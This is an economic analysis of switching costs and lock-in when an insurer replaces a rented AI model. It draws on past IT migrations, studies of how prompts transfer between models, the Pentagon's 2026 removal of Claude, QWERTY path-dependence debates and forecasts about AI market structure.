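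*TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown* (Lunn, 2019) reports that the failure cost TSB £330m in compensation, fraud losses and other expenses, while Tech Monitor gives £366m. Both sums are on top of what TSB had planned to spend on the migration. Of the £176.4m that TSB had lost by the middle of 2018, only £30.7m went on trying to fix the problems, while £29.9m was waived fees and charges and £115.8m was for customers (Which?, 2018). The insurer's $2m for disruption may therefore be the least reliable part of its estimate, although the work it would have to repeat costs three times as much.

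Amazon's consumer business completed a much larger move. In October 2019, after several years' work, the company announced that it had switched off the last of nearly 7,500 Oracle databases. More than 100 teams had transferred 75 petabytes of data, and Amazon reported that its database costs had fallen by over 60%. It did not move some third-party software that was tightly bound to Oracle. Amazon published neither a budget nor the cost of the work, and because it sells the databases it moved to, it had a commercial interest in presenting the move favorably. It also had advantages that the insurer lacks, including engineers who had built the replacement and could change it.

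The inquiry reports on these four cases are useful evidence of why migrations fail, but they can't show how often, because governments only commission such long reports on failures, such as payroll systems that leave nurses unpaid. Queensland paid IBM over four times the contract price and Birmingham has spent more than six times its budget, while the median project in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data cost what was budgeted.

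The larger dataset has the opposite bias, if anything. It omits cancelled projects, and only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers contacted agreed to share their data. Firms that track their costs and are willing to reveal them probably manage projects better than most. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls obtaining valid data the hardest part of reference-class forecasting, and warns that past projects may not help predict an unprecedented outcome.

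### Mainframe customers who stayed

A record of completed moves also leaves out organizations that considered the cost and decided not to move. Economists studied some of them when most large organizations did their computing on mainframes, big central computers whose software often would not run on another maker's machine.

In a 1993 paper on federal computer procurement, Shane Greenstein found that American agencies favoured the companies that had supplied their existing mainframes, even after he allowed for other reasons why a particular agency might suit a particular supplier. Agencies were also less likely to choose a system that could not run their existing software. These agencies are a closer match for the insurer than orange juice buyers are, because each had written programs and trained staff around its machines. But Greenstein observed which supplier won, so his results show that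 moving was costly without estimating the cost of any one move.

By the early 1990s, networks of smaller computers could do much of the work of mainframes for less. In a 1996 paper, Timothy Bresnahan and Greenstein studied which mainframe users moved to them. They used the term co-invention for the work that users do to make a new technology useful to themselves. An organization with complicated programs had to redesign them and the procedures around them, and the makers of the new machines could not do this for it. Organizations that could adapt cheaply tended to move first, while those with the most complicated systems waited, even where they had a lot to gain.

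Organizations that have already changed AI supplier may therefore be a misleading guide to the insurer's own switching costs. Those with simple arrangements switch first, and their bills will look small. Before relying on another firm's figure, the insurer should find out how many of that firm's procedures had to change.

### Where the money would go in an AI replacement

The older migrations and an AI replacement have many of the same costs, but probably in different proportions.

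| Part of the cost | In the older migrations | In replacing an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Converting data | Often large, since records had to fit a new structure | Small if the main database stays where it is |
| Finding out what the system must do | Large, and easy to cut short | Large where the model has been settling cases that no written rule covers |
| Rebuilding connections | Large | Smaller, because programmers can write and test them quickly |
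| Checking behaviour | Comparison with known rules | Larger, because any answer may change |
| Training staff | New screens and procedures | New kinds of error to look for |

Data conversion caused much of Birmingham's trouble. The insurer's policies and claims can stay in the same database whichever model reads them, so it would mostly have to export the notes that the old system had stored. Checking the new model's behaviour is harder than checking a payroll program's. A payroll program applies fixed rules, so a clerk with a calculator can work out what it should have paid. Deciding whether a claim looks suspicious takes something more like judgement, and a new model can match the old one on every obvious case and still differ on the awkward ones.

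Several recent experiments have tested prompts tuned for one model on another. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), which used chess puzzles, the second model did better with the transferred prompt in 31 of 49 pairings, worse in 16 and the same in two. One prompt tuned for a weaker model raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports a similar pattern on reasoning tasks. Prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 usually also helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, though generally by less, and in a few cases they did worse than the prompt researchers started with.

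How well a tuned prompt carries over to a new model seems to depend on what the tuning changed. *APO-DD* (2026) used a small Qwen model to tune prompts for sorting a busy group chat into its separate conversations, rewriting the instructions in some prompts and changing the layout of the chat in others. On a Gemma model, the rewritten instructions nearly always still helped, but most of the layout changes made the results worse than no tuning at all, although they had consistently helped Qwen. This fits the split between the insurer's claims rules and its workarounds for one model's habits, but it is only a hint because the study covered one task and two small models.

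A prompt can also fail completely on a new model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers cut the examples in prompts to the minimum one model needed, then tested the shortened prompts on other models. Most still worked, but one shortened for a Qwen model failed on all five others. An insurer that trims its prompts to save money may be making them harder to move to another model.

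Average scores can hide many changes in individual answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) gave models prompts tuned for other models, on a test of whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by only 1.4% on average, but nearly one answer in ten differed from what the same model had given before it received the borrowed prompt. At that rate, about 96 of every thousand claims decisions would change, some for the better and some for the worse.

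Finding the bad changes takes more cases than checking that the system works. Fifty claims are enough to test whether prompts and workflows function at all. But if the new model makes a particular serious mistake in 1% of claims, a fifty-claim trial will miss it about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). The insurer would need about 300 claims for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake once, and more to estimate how common it is. Someone who knows the rules has to judge the doubtful answers, so most of the cost of this testing is experienced people's time.

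These experiments all moved single prompts. Agents are probably more sensitive to a change of model, because each step builds on the previous one. If the change made each of an agent's twenty steps go wrong 1% of the time, about 18% of claims would contain at least one mistake, unless a later step caught it. The agent software can partly offset this effect or make it worse.

### Using AI to do the moving

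Almost all of this record comes from a time when people wrote and checked the code. AI now does much of that work, so the same migration should cost less than it did in 2010 or 2018. A recent example comes from video games. A game's maker normally sells the finished program and keeps the source code, the version programmers can read and change. Volunteer teams used to spend years working backwards from a finished game to source code that would produce it. By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to do this, according to a 404 Media article on the closure of decomp.dev, a site that such projects used. The site's announcement said AI had broken the community side of the work.

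TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that decompiling a game suits AI agents because software can check the result against the original. An agent rewrites a small piece of the game, turns it into machine instructions and compares these with those in the original, trying again if they differ. No person has to read the failed attempts, and a wrong guess harms nobody. The original also stays the same throughout, and it fully defines what the game should do.

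Some of the insurer's work is like this. A program that moves stored notes into a new format can check that every note arrived, and a rebuilt connection to the claims database either returns the same record as the old one or doesn't. Even a payroll comes fairly close while the old system is still running, because software can compare every payslip from the two systems. Queensland's old payroll system paid staff until the new one took over, so AI could have found many of the discrepancies quickly, though somebody would still have had to decide which payslip was right.

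Past software migrations are a poor guide to the cost of replacing the claims model's judgement. The insurer could have an agent adjust the new model's prompts until its answers matched the old model's on ten thousand past claims, but this would also copy the old model's mistakes. Approvals and staff training would still take time.

Suppose that $2m of the insurer's $6m of repeated work is programming that software can check automatically, and that AI cuts that cost by three-quarters. The cost of replacement falls from $8m to $6.5m, and the highest fee worth paying falls from $6m to about $5.6m a year. The saving is useful but modest, because most of the bill is for work that AI can't check by itself. It would be larger for a software company whose code comes with thousands of automatic tests, and smaller for a firm whose main investment is its staff's experience.

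The comparison with games also depends on the original system still being available. A customer that rents its model can't ask it new questions after the contract ends or the supplier withdraws the model. The insurer can prepare for this cheaply by saving a few thousand claims now, along with the model's answers and the corrections its staff made.

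## Comparing forecast with outcome in the Pentagon's removal of Claude

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense gave itself six months to stop using Anthropic's Claude, an AI model it had come to rely on. People close to the work predicted that replacing it would take from three to 18 months. A little over seven months after the order, an official said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The case lets us compare forecasts of an AI replacement with what happened, though one case can't form a reference class.

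### Four suppliers, one approved model

*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site Genbeta, traces the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic to November 2024. That month, Anthropic partnered with Amazon's cloud business and the defence software company Palantir to bring Claude to intelligence and defence agencies. Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks.

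In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200m. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes them as agreements to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting".

The Pentagon therefore had four suppliers, but this gave it little protection. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February that the other three companies' models were available only on unclassified systems, so the Pentagon had nothing to switch to for classified work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the leadership had a "whoa moment" when they realized they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

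### A dispute over who decides

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official argues that the exclusions left a large grey area, and that the military couldn't negotiate each use with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's position that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

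They disagreed about what had happened as well as about principles. The official said an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, in a way that implied disapproval, whether the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic flatly denied this and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

No contract could list every military use of a language model in advance, so any agreement would be incomplete. The argument was over residual control rights, or who would decide the doubtful cases. Under the Pentagon's wording, the government would decide, within the law, while Anthropic's exclusions would let the company refuse. The government blacked out large parts of the documents that Biddle obtained, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of this the 2025 contract had already settled.

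Each side had some leverage. Officials admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive and that rival models were "just behind" for specialized government work. But the rivals had already agreed to lift their usual safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified work and were negotiating over classified work. One official told Axios that the dispute also helped the Pentagon show these companies how firmly it would negotiate. A customer that buys from several suppliers can gain from a reputation for toughness, just as a supplier can lose from a reputation for exploiting its customers.

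The government also had powers that ordinary customers don't. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for US adversaries, and allowed six months for the handover. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Hegseth also ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in early March. *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reports that Hegseth told Congress no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

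Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the $200m at stake in the contract. The insurer, by contrast, can only threaten to take away one $4m account.

Hegseth wrote that the military would never be "held hostage" by technology companies, which is close to an accusation of hold-up. The accusation only partly fits, because although Anthropic was in a position that makes hold-up possible, it was refusing certain uses, not asking for more money, and it lost the customer by refusing. Still, depending on one supplier is a risk whether the supplier acts on principle or out of greed, since a customer that needs the forbidden use has to find another supplier in either case.

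### Scoring the forecasts

Before the order, Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) cited sources who expected the military to need three months or longer to regain access to such a powerful tool on its classified networks. After the order, Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. These forecasts and Hegseth's deadline refer to different events, so each needs to be compared with its own outcome.

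| Forecast or deadline | What it refers to | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Three months or longer | A comparable model on classified networks | Rival models still in testing after a little over three months |
| Six months | The end of all use of Claude | About 90% moved after six and a half months, and use over by 5 October |
| 12 to 18 months | Certification of a new system | No published record |

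The evidence on testing comes from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), published on 8 June. Michael gave reporters the 90% figure on 10 September, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The official said on 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to Genbeta, which cites the BBC.

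The forecast of "three months or longer" was right, but it would also have been right if the work had taken three years, so anyone planning a replacement needs an upper estimate too.

Saunders's range may not have applied to much of the work, because he was talking about replacing a whole system, and in some cases the Pentagon kept the software and changed only the model inside it. Nobody has published when the replacements were certified, so he may have been right about certification where it applied. But an official who used his range to predict when Claude would be gone would have been wrong by at least five months.

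Hegseth's six months came closest, missing by about five weeks. It was an order, though, and presumably helped to bring about the result.

Michael didn't say what his 90% was a percentage of. The figure would differ depending on whether he counted applications, users or hours of work, and the last tenth of the applications might account for most of the difficulty of replacing Claude. If his figure was right, the department dealt with the remaining tenth in less than four weeks, about the same pace as before. Either the remainder wasn't unusually hard or some offices stopped using Claude for a task without replacing it.

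Some evidence suggests that offices did this earlier in the year. Air Force Times reports that staff had begun using Microsoft Excel for some of the searches of large datasets that Claude used to do. An organization can stop using a system on time and still lose part of what the system did. A replacement estimate should include that loss, even though it won't appear on any supplier's invoice.

### When did Claude leave Maven?

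The most important system affected was Maven, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. On 10 September Michael said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". Genbeta, citing the BBC, reports that Claude was still in use in Maven in late September. The BBC's sources were former defence officials and contractors, most of them anonymous, who described Claude as fundamental to processing large amounts of information.

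The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, and both could be partly true. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said users who build AI applications choose which models to use. So Palantir may have moved most of Maven to other models by the summer while some users kept Claude. One account could also be wrong. Michael was defending the designation in court and had reason to present the removal as nearly finished, while former officials may have been working from old information.

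Sankar also said on 11 October that the replacement had no operational impact. That is hard to reconcile with the staff who went back to Excel, unless he meant only military operations. He also has a commercial interest in making this claim, since he said the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's growth.

Another organization's report that it has "replaced" a model is therefore weak evidence until someone says when the old model was last used. The insurer could avoid this ambiguity in its own records by counting the move as complete only after a full month with no requests to the old system.

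### Minutes to install, months to replace

A source close to Palantir said that swapping one model for another was simple, and Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that it would take minutes. The Pentagon also found a new supplier quickly, with OpenAI announcing a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, according to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office. Yet in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements.

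Security reviews account for some of that gap, because every replacement had to pass them before it could be used on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months".

Rebuilding took time as well. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, and one said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the department expected to lose agents they had created to sift through data. An inventory like the insurer's should identify these supplier-specific items.

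Staff also had to learn how the new models fail. Kahn worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The same human specificity ties the insurer's claims handlers to their present model, but unfamiliar mistakes could be much more serious in intelligence analysis.

The rivals seem to have improved in the meantime. In the spring, an IT contractor complained that Grok, xAI's model, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael said, Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. He was not a neutral judge, but rival models change a good deal in six months, and that alone may make a replacement estimate from February too high by September.

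The Pentagon didn't want an exact substitute for Claude. The Intercept (2026) reports that it asked OpenAI for a special version with "minimal refusal rates". Scientific American reports that OpenAI at first accepted the demand for flexibility but, after a backlash from the public and its own staff, added surveillance restrictions like those Anthropic had wanted. A customer that leaves a supplier over terms of use may find that the next supplier wants some of the same terms.

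### Waiting for a settlement

Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would reach an agreement before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to a rival and removing Claude in a way they could reverse.

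Waiting was reasonable for an individual office, since a settlement would have made rebuilding unnecessary. Events sometimes seemed to favour waiting. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. A few days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he trusted the company.

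*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 3 September Michael insisted that the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

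On 25 September an appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic disagreed and said it might ask the full court to review the decision. By then nearly all the work had moved, so the ruling mainly made it less likely that Claude would soon return.

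Meanwhile, the department was adding alternatives for its unclassified work. On 31 August, it made ChatGPT and Grok available alongside Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its general AI service. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official as saying the aim was to prevent "AI vendor lock". Preventing it depends on whether the department tests and approves more than one model for the same job, which it had failed to do for classified work before the dispute.

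### Applying the Pentagon's experience elsewhere

Seven months is probably longer than the technical work required, because some staff were waiting for a settlement. An ordinary organization may still need more time, because few companies could put as much pressure on their staff or attract as much help from suppliers. The president had ordered the change, and one official said that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Three large rivals already had Pentagon contracts and badly wanted the classified work.

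The Pentagon also used Claude less deeply than a company might. Kahn described it as more like a chatbot than an agent, running on top of existing software and unable to launch a weapon. Her description seems to fit most of the operators better than it fits the developers who had built agents and wrote code with Claude. The insurer's system handles claims, so the insurer's switch might be more like the developers'.

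Nobody has published how much the replacement cost. The $200m was the most the Pentagon could have paid Anthropic under the contract, and it doesn't measure the cost of leaving. Saunders called that cost substantial and mentioned lost productivity but gave no figure. The case therefore can't be used to check the insurer's $8m.

It can help the insurer check one part of that estimate, which is how long it might have to pay for two systems. If its own move took seven months and it paid both suppliers in full throughout, the second fee would be about $2.3m (7/12 of $4m). That is more than the $2m it has allowed for disruption, and any errors in handling claims would add to it.

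## Forecasting whether dependence will grow

The insurer expects that a replacement would cost $8m now. To decide how long its next contract should run, it also has to guess whether leaving will be harder when that contract ends. Its dependence could grow because it keeps adding to its own arrangements, or because so many other organizations choose the same system that the alternatives become less useful.

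### How an early lead can settle the outcome

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) modelled two technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Two kinds of adopter each have a natural preference for a different technology. They arrive in random order, and each one picks whichever technology is best at that moment and keeps it.

Suppose the adopters are software firms, which prefer AI system A, and insurers, which prefer system B. Either kind is equally likely to arrive next, and each adopter receives the following value:

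| Adopter | From system A | From system B |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | 15, plus 2 for each earlier adopter of A | 10, plus 2 for each earlier adopter of B |
| Insurer | 10, plus 2 for each earlier adopter of A | 15, plus 2 for each earlier adopter of B |

At first, software firms choose A and insurers choose B. Insurers give up B when A gets far enough ahead:

lead at which insurers switch to A = B's advantage for insurers ÷ value of each earlier adopter = 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5

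A lead of three is therefore enough to determine every later choice. If four software firms have chosen A and one insurer has chosen B, the next insurer gets 18 from A and 17 from B, so it takes A. Every later adopter also takes A, and its lead keeps growing. If B gets three ahead instead, new software firms choose B as well.

The two systems are equally good overall, so each starts with an even chance of winning. If the first arrival is a software firm, A's chance rises to two in three. On average, the winner is decided after nine arrivals. At that point, a discount worth slightly more than 1 would persuade the next insurer to choose the other system, but after ten more organizations had adopted A, the discount would have to be worth more than 21.

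Three of Arthur's assumptions fit AI poorly. His adopters choose only once, whereas AI customers can switch at a cost. Nobody owns or prices his technologies, but an AI supplier that has fallen behind can cut its price. This version of his model also assumes that each new adopter adds as much value as the last, but Arthur notes that both technologies can survive if these gains level off.

### Whether QWERTY was a mistake

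David used this kind of model to explain the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a printer, rearranged his typewriter's keys by trial and error to stop its metal arms from jamming. The gun maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. The United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in 1880. Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers adapted it to Remington's keyboard from the start.

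David argued that a small lead became a standard because a machine was useful only to someone trained on its layout, a layout became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and typists couldn't easily relearn. He concluded that the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout supposedly paid for itself within ten days.

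Liebowitz and Margolis's *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. Their article *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) discusses a Navy report they found at a Dvorak organization. In the report, typists retrained on Dvorak improved by 75%, and those given more QWERTY training improved by 28%. But the report used the average of the first four tests as the QWERTY group's starting speed, and only the first test for the Dvorak group. That difference alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

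A better test followed in the 1950s, when the US General Services Administration was considering a switch to Dvorak. Ten typists trained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists who received matching practice. This is good evidence that experienced typists shouldn't have switched, but weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should have learned in 1890.

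Liebowitz and Margolis point out that QWERTY had serious competition at the time of that earlier choice. In 1888 a typist using a Caligraph, which had a different layout, reached a championship speed of 126 words a minute. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient answers to the needs of their time. The case that QWERTY was a large and lasting mistake is therefore weak, but David's three conditions can still explain why nearly everyone ended up with the same keyboard.

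### Which kind of lock-in is worth fixing

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- First-degree: an early choice persists and does no harm. The insurer picks one of two equally good systems and stays with it.
- Second-degree: the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that it would. A rival's model unexpectedly becomes much better after the insurer has signed.
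- Third-degree: people know of a better arrangement that they could achieve, and fail to achieve it. This is the only kind that is a remediable mistake.

The insurer that turned down a $7.6m saving because moving would cost $8m was locked in, but staying was not a mistake. Suppose nine other insurers are in the same position, and each of the ten would spend $1m of its $8m on building much the same test set. If they shared one, each would pay $100,000 for it, so moving would cost each insurer $7.1m and leave it $500,000 better off. Staying would then be a third-degree mistake if the insurers knew that arranging to share would cost less than they would gain.

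Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that such mistakes are common, because someone who owns a better technology can subsidize early adopters and recover the money later. AI suppliers can do this, but richer backers of a worse system can also buy early customers. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) warn in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* that alliances of established companies could use aggressive pricing to lock in business customers, who would stay even after better alternatives appeared.

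In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David (1997) rejected the three degrees of path dependence as misleading for policy and of limited use to historians. They are more useful to a buyer, who needs to know whether cooperating with other customers could make leaving worthwhile.

### Where AI has increasing returns

Search engines and social networks improved as they gained users, partly because the users supplied data. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, describe how this feedback helps strong companies get stronger. In generative AI, however, such feedback loops seem to be "largely absent", according to *Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy paper on competition in the industry. A supplier could create one by training its models on customers' work, but most companies have been reluctant to allow that.

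Shared tools and extensions could also favour a leader, since developers prefer to write for the system with the most users. So far this effect is weak. OpenAI's store for customized chatbots was unsuccessful, and Claude has too few plugins to make leaving it much harder.

Staff trained on a particular AI product are the closest parallel to the typists. If most claims handlers had already used one product, an insurer that chose it could train new employees more quickly. But people instruct these systems in ordinary language, so much of the skill probably carries over to other products.

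Stored organizational memory, by contrast, ties a customer to a supplier without making the system better for other customers. The insurer's notes about unreliable garages don't help a software firm. The insurer's switching cost could therefore rise every year even if no single supplier came to dominate the AI market.

Common interfaces and routing services make an early lead harder to keep, and the best model changes so often that a leader has little time to build on its position. None of this helps the insurer move its stored notes to another provider's model, unless it keeps them somewhere that model can read.

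### Narayanan and Kapur's forecast

Easy switching between models might push suppliers to make their other products harder to leave. *Up the Stack*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapur that Machine Learning Times dates to 10 July 2026, argues that suppliers have already begun doing this.

Narayanan and Kapur start from an economic result called the Bertrand paradox. When two suppliers sell the same thing at the same cost, each gains by slightly undercutting the other until the price just covers the cost of one more unit. They think AI models come unusually close to this. At least three companies make similar leading models at similar cost, customers can compare them on public tests, and anyone can buy from anywhere. Suppliers can change prices freely, and competition from cheaper models makes collusion unlikely.

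Narayanan and Kapur's historical evidence comes from six industries that needed expensive infrastructure. Builders of railways, electricity networks, telecoms and airlines mostly failed to keep much of the value they created. Airlines, for example, typically earn net margins of 2–4%. Cloud providers avoided this by making their services hard to leave, and the chipmaker TSMC did so by becoming nearly the only company able to make the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge that the history is open to dispute, since their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar blames regulation for the low returns of railway, electricity and telecom companies.

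They also calculate that AI companies can't make up for thin margins by selling more. Recovering $4tn–$8tn of investment over five years at a net margin of 5% would take $16tn–$32tn of revenue a year. This may overstate the revenue needed, because companies normally deduct a share of what their equipment cost before calculating net profit, so recovering the whole investment from net profit would count much of that cost twice. The argument about price competition doesn't depend on this calculation.

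Narayanan and Kapur see two ways suppliers could profit. One company could get so far ahead that it had no real rivals, which they consider unlikely, or suppliers could make their money from products built on top of the models. ChatGPT already brings in most of OpenAI's revenue. Suppliers are also sending engineers to redesign customers' work and building agents that run inside a company's main business systems.

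The furthest step is a "digital worker" that belongs to every team. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, may be the first such release from a major AI company. Such a system could learn things nobody in the organization had written down. They warn that the system becomes "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired" unless the customer can take that knowledge elsewhere.

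When an experienced claims handler resigns, the insurer loses one person's knowledge and can ask colleagues to fill the gap. Replacing a digital worker could remove knowledge from every team on the same day. Customers may anticipate this, and Narayanan and Kapur expect digital workers to meet more resistance than any other product.

Models can become cheaper while customers become more dependent. Suppose competition cuts a rival's fee for the insurer's work from $4m to $2m a year, but an embedded agent raises the cost of replacing the incumbent from $8m to $14m. With four years remaining, the highest fee worth paying the incumbent falls only from $6m a year ($4m + $8m ÷ 4) to $5.5m ($2m + $14m ÷ 4). The incumbent can now charge almost $3.5m a year more than a rival, up from almost $2m.

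### Their doubts about each source of lock-in

Narayanan and Kapur describe four ways suppliers might keep customers, and a pricing method that could help suppliers profit from keeping them. They have reservations about most of these ideas.

| Strategy | How it would work | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Memory, documents and workflows build up around one supplier's agents | Much of the data sits in other companies' software, and open standards could make agents easy to swap |
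| Ecosystem | More users attract more extensions or provide training data | Extensions haven't caught on, and companies guard their data |
| Commercial terms | Long contracts, prepaid credits and bundles discourage switching | Skilled buyers will demand portability, and regulators can easily spot restrictive contracts |
| Behaviour | Staff lose old skills, learn one product or become attached to it | Some of these effects are new and poorly understood |
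| Charging for results | The supplier takes a share of savings or a fee per completed task | Results are hard to measure, and both sides can manipulate them |

Bundling is mainly open to companies such as Microsoft and Google, which can add AI to office software that customers already buy. Charging for results, such as a fee for each resolved support request, would reward customers for putting several problems into one request and suppliers for closing requests they hadn't solved.

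Narayanan and Kapur also suggest, more speculatively, that suppliers could benefit from work that a buyer can't judge even afterwards, such as legal advice. Buyers of such work rely on reputation, so they may be slow to change AI supplier even when switching would cost them almost nothing. A good test set would weaken this effect for the insurer, which could use it to compare two systems' decisions directly.

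Embedding seems the most likely of these to affect the insurer, because it happens through ordinary use and doesn't depend on other customers. Even if the insurer can export its stored notes, an agent's habits may depend on how one supplier's software selects and uses them.

### Competing forecasts

Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, expect most of the profit from AI to go to hardware makers and to whoever puts the models to work, rather than to the model companies. They see model companies as caught between customers who can switch instantly and suppliers who each have a monopoly. Narayanan and Kapur largely agree about where the profit lies, but object that nothing stops a model company from doing the implementation work itself.

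Recent prices partly support the idea that models are becoming interchangeable. *A Change in AI Strategy* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that prices fell 41% while use rose 50%, and that OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80% to win customers. If the first two figures cover the same purchases, total spending fell by about 11% (0.59 × 1.5 ≈ 0.89). Prices can also fall because models become cheaper to run, so a price cut alone doesn't show that suppliers are losing their margins.

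In *AI Value Capture*, for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) see profits moving towards the model companies. The economist Brad DeLong, reconstructing their reasoning, reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year. This margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, but before the cost of training new models. In *From Tokens to Work*, dslevy gives the usual explanation: customers still want the best models, and there isn't enough computing power for rivals to compete the profits away.

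Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to be temporary. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives some support for this view. It estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If these developers can outbid the current users of the rest, their own shortage could ease even without new data centres.

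High margins could also arise because customers prefer Claude or already find it hard to leave. Each forecast therefore needs a test that would give a different result if one of the others were true.

| Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| An early lead will give one system most of the market | New customers keep choosing smaller rivals that suit them better |
| Suppliers will stay interchangeable | Long-standing customers keep paying much more than new ones for the same work |
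| Embedded products will make leaving costly | Customers with embedded agents move to rivals about as cheaply as those who only rent a model |
| Scarce computing power will sustain margins | Margins collapse while computing power is still scarce |

If profit margins from selling access to models alone stayed high after computing power became plentiful, that would also count against Narayanan and Kapur's claim about price competition. High margins during a shortage can't refute the claim, because Narayanan and Kapur give no date for when the market will settle.

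The insurer can test the forecast about embedded products on its own system. Once a year, it could export the system's notes, give them to a rival vendor's model and have both systems process the same few hundred old claims. If the rival model needs more correction each year, even as models improve, switching is probably becoming harder.

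## Deciding whether to run a model in-house

An insurer that expects its switching cost to rise could stop renting AI from a supplier. Vertical integration is the classic remedy for hold-up, as when newspapers own their presses. The insurer can't afford to buy an AI company, but it can download an open-weight model and run it on computers that it owns or leases, which engineers call self-hosting.

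### How ownership affects investment

In *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), Hart recalls that he and Sanford Grossman spent ten days in 1983 working out how a firm differs from a contract. Their answer became property-rights theory, which treats ownership as residual control rights. Hart developed it further with John Moore.

Hart returns to the power plant beside a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but nobody can list every impurity in a contract. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to supply it. The mine's owner can then demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. If the plant's owner had bought the mine, they could have ordered it to supply the cleaner coal.

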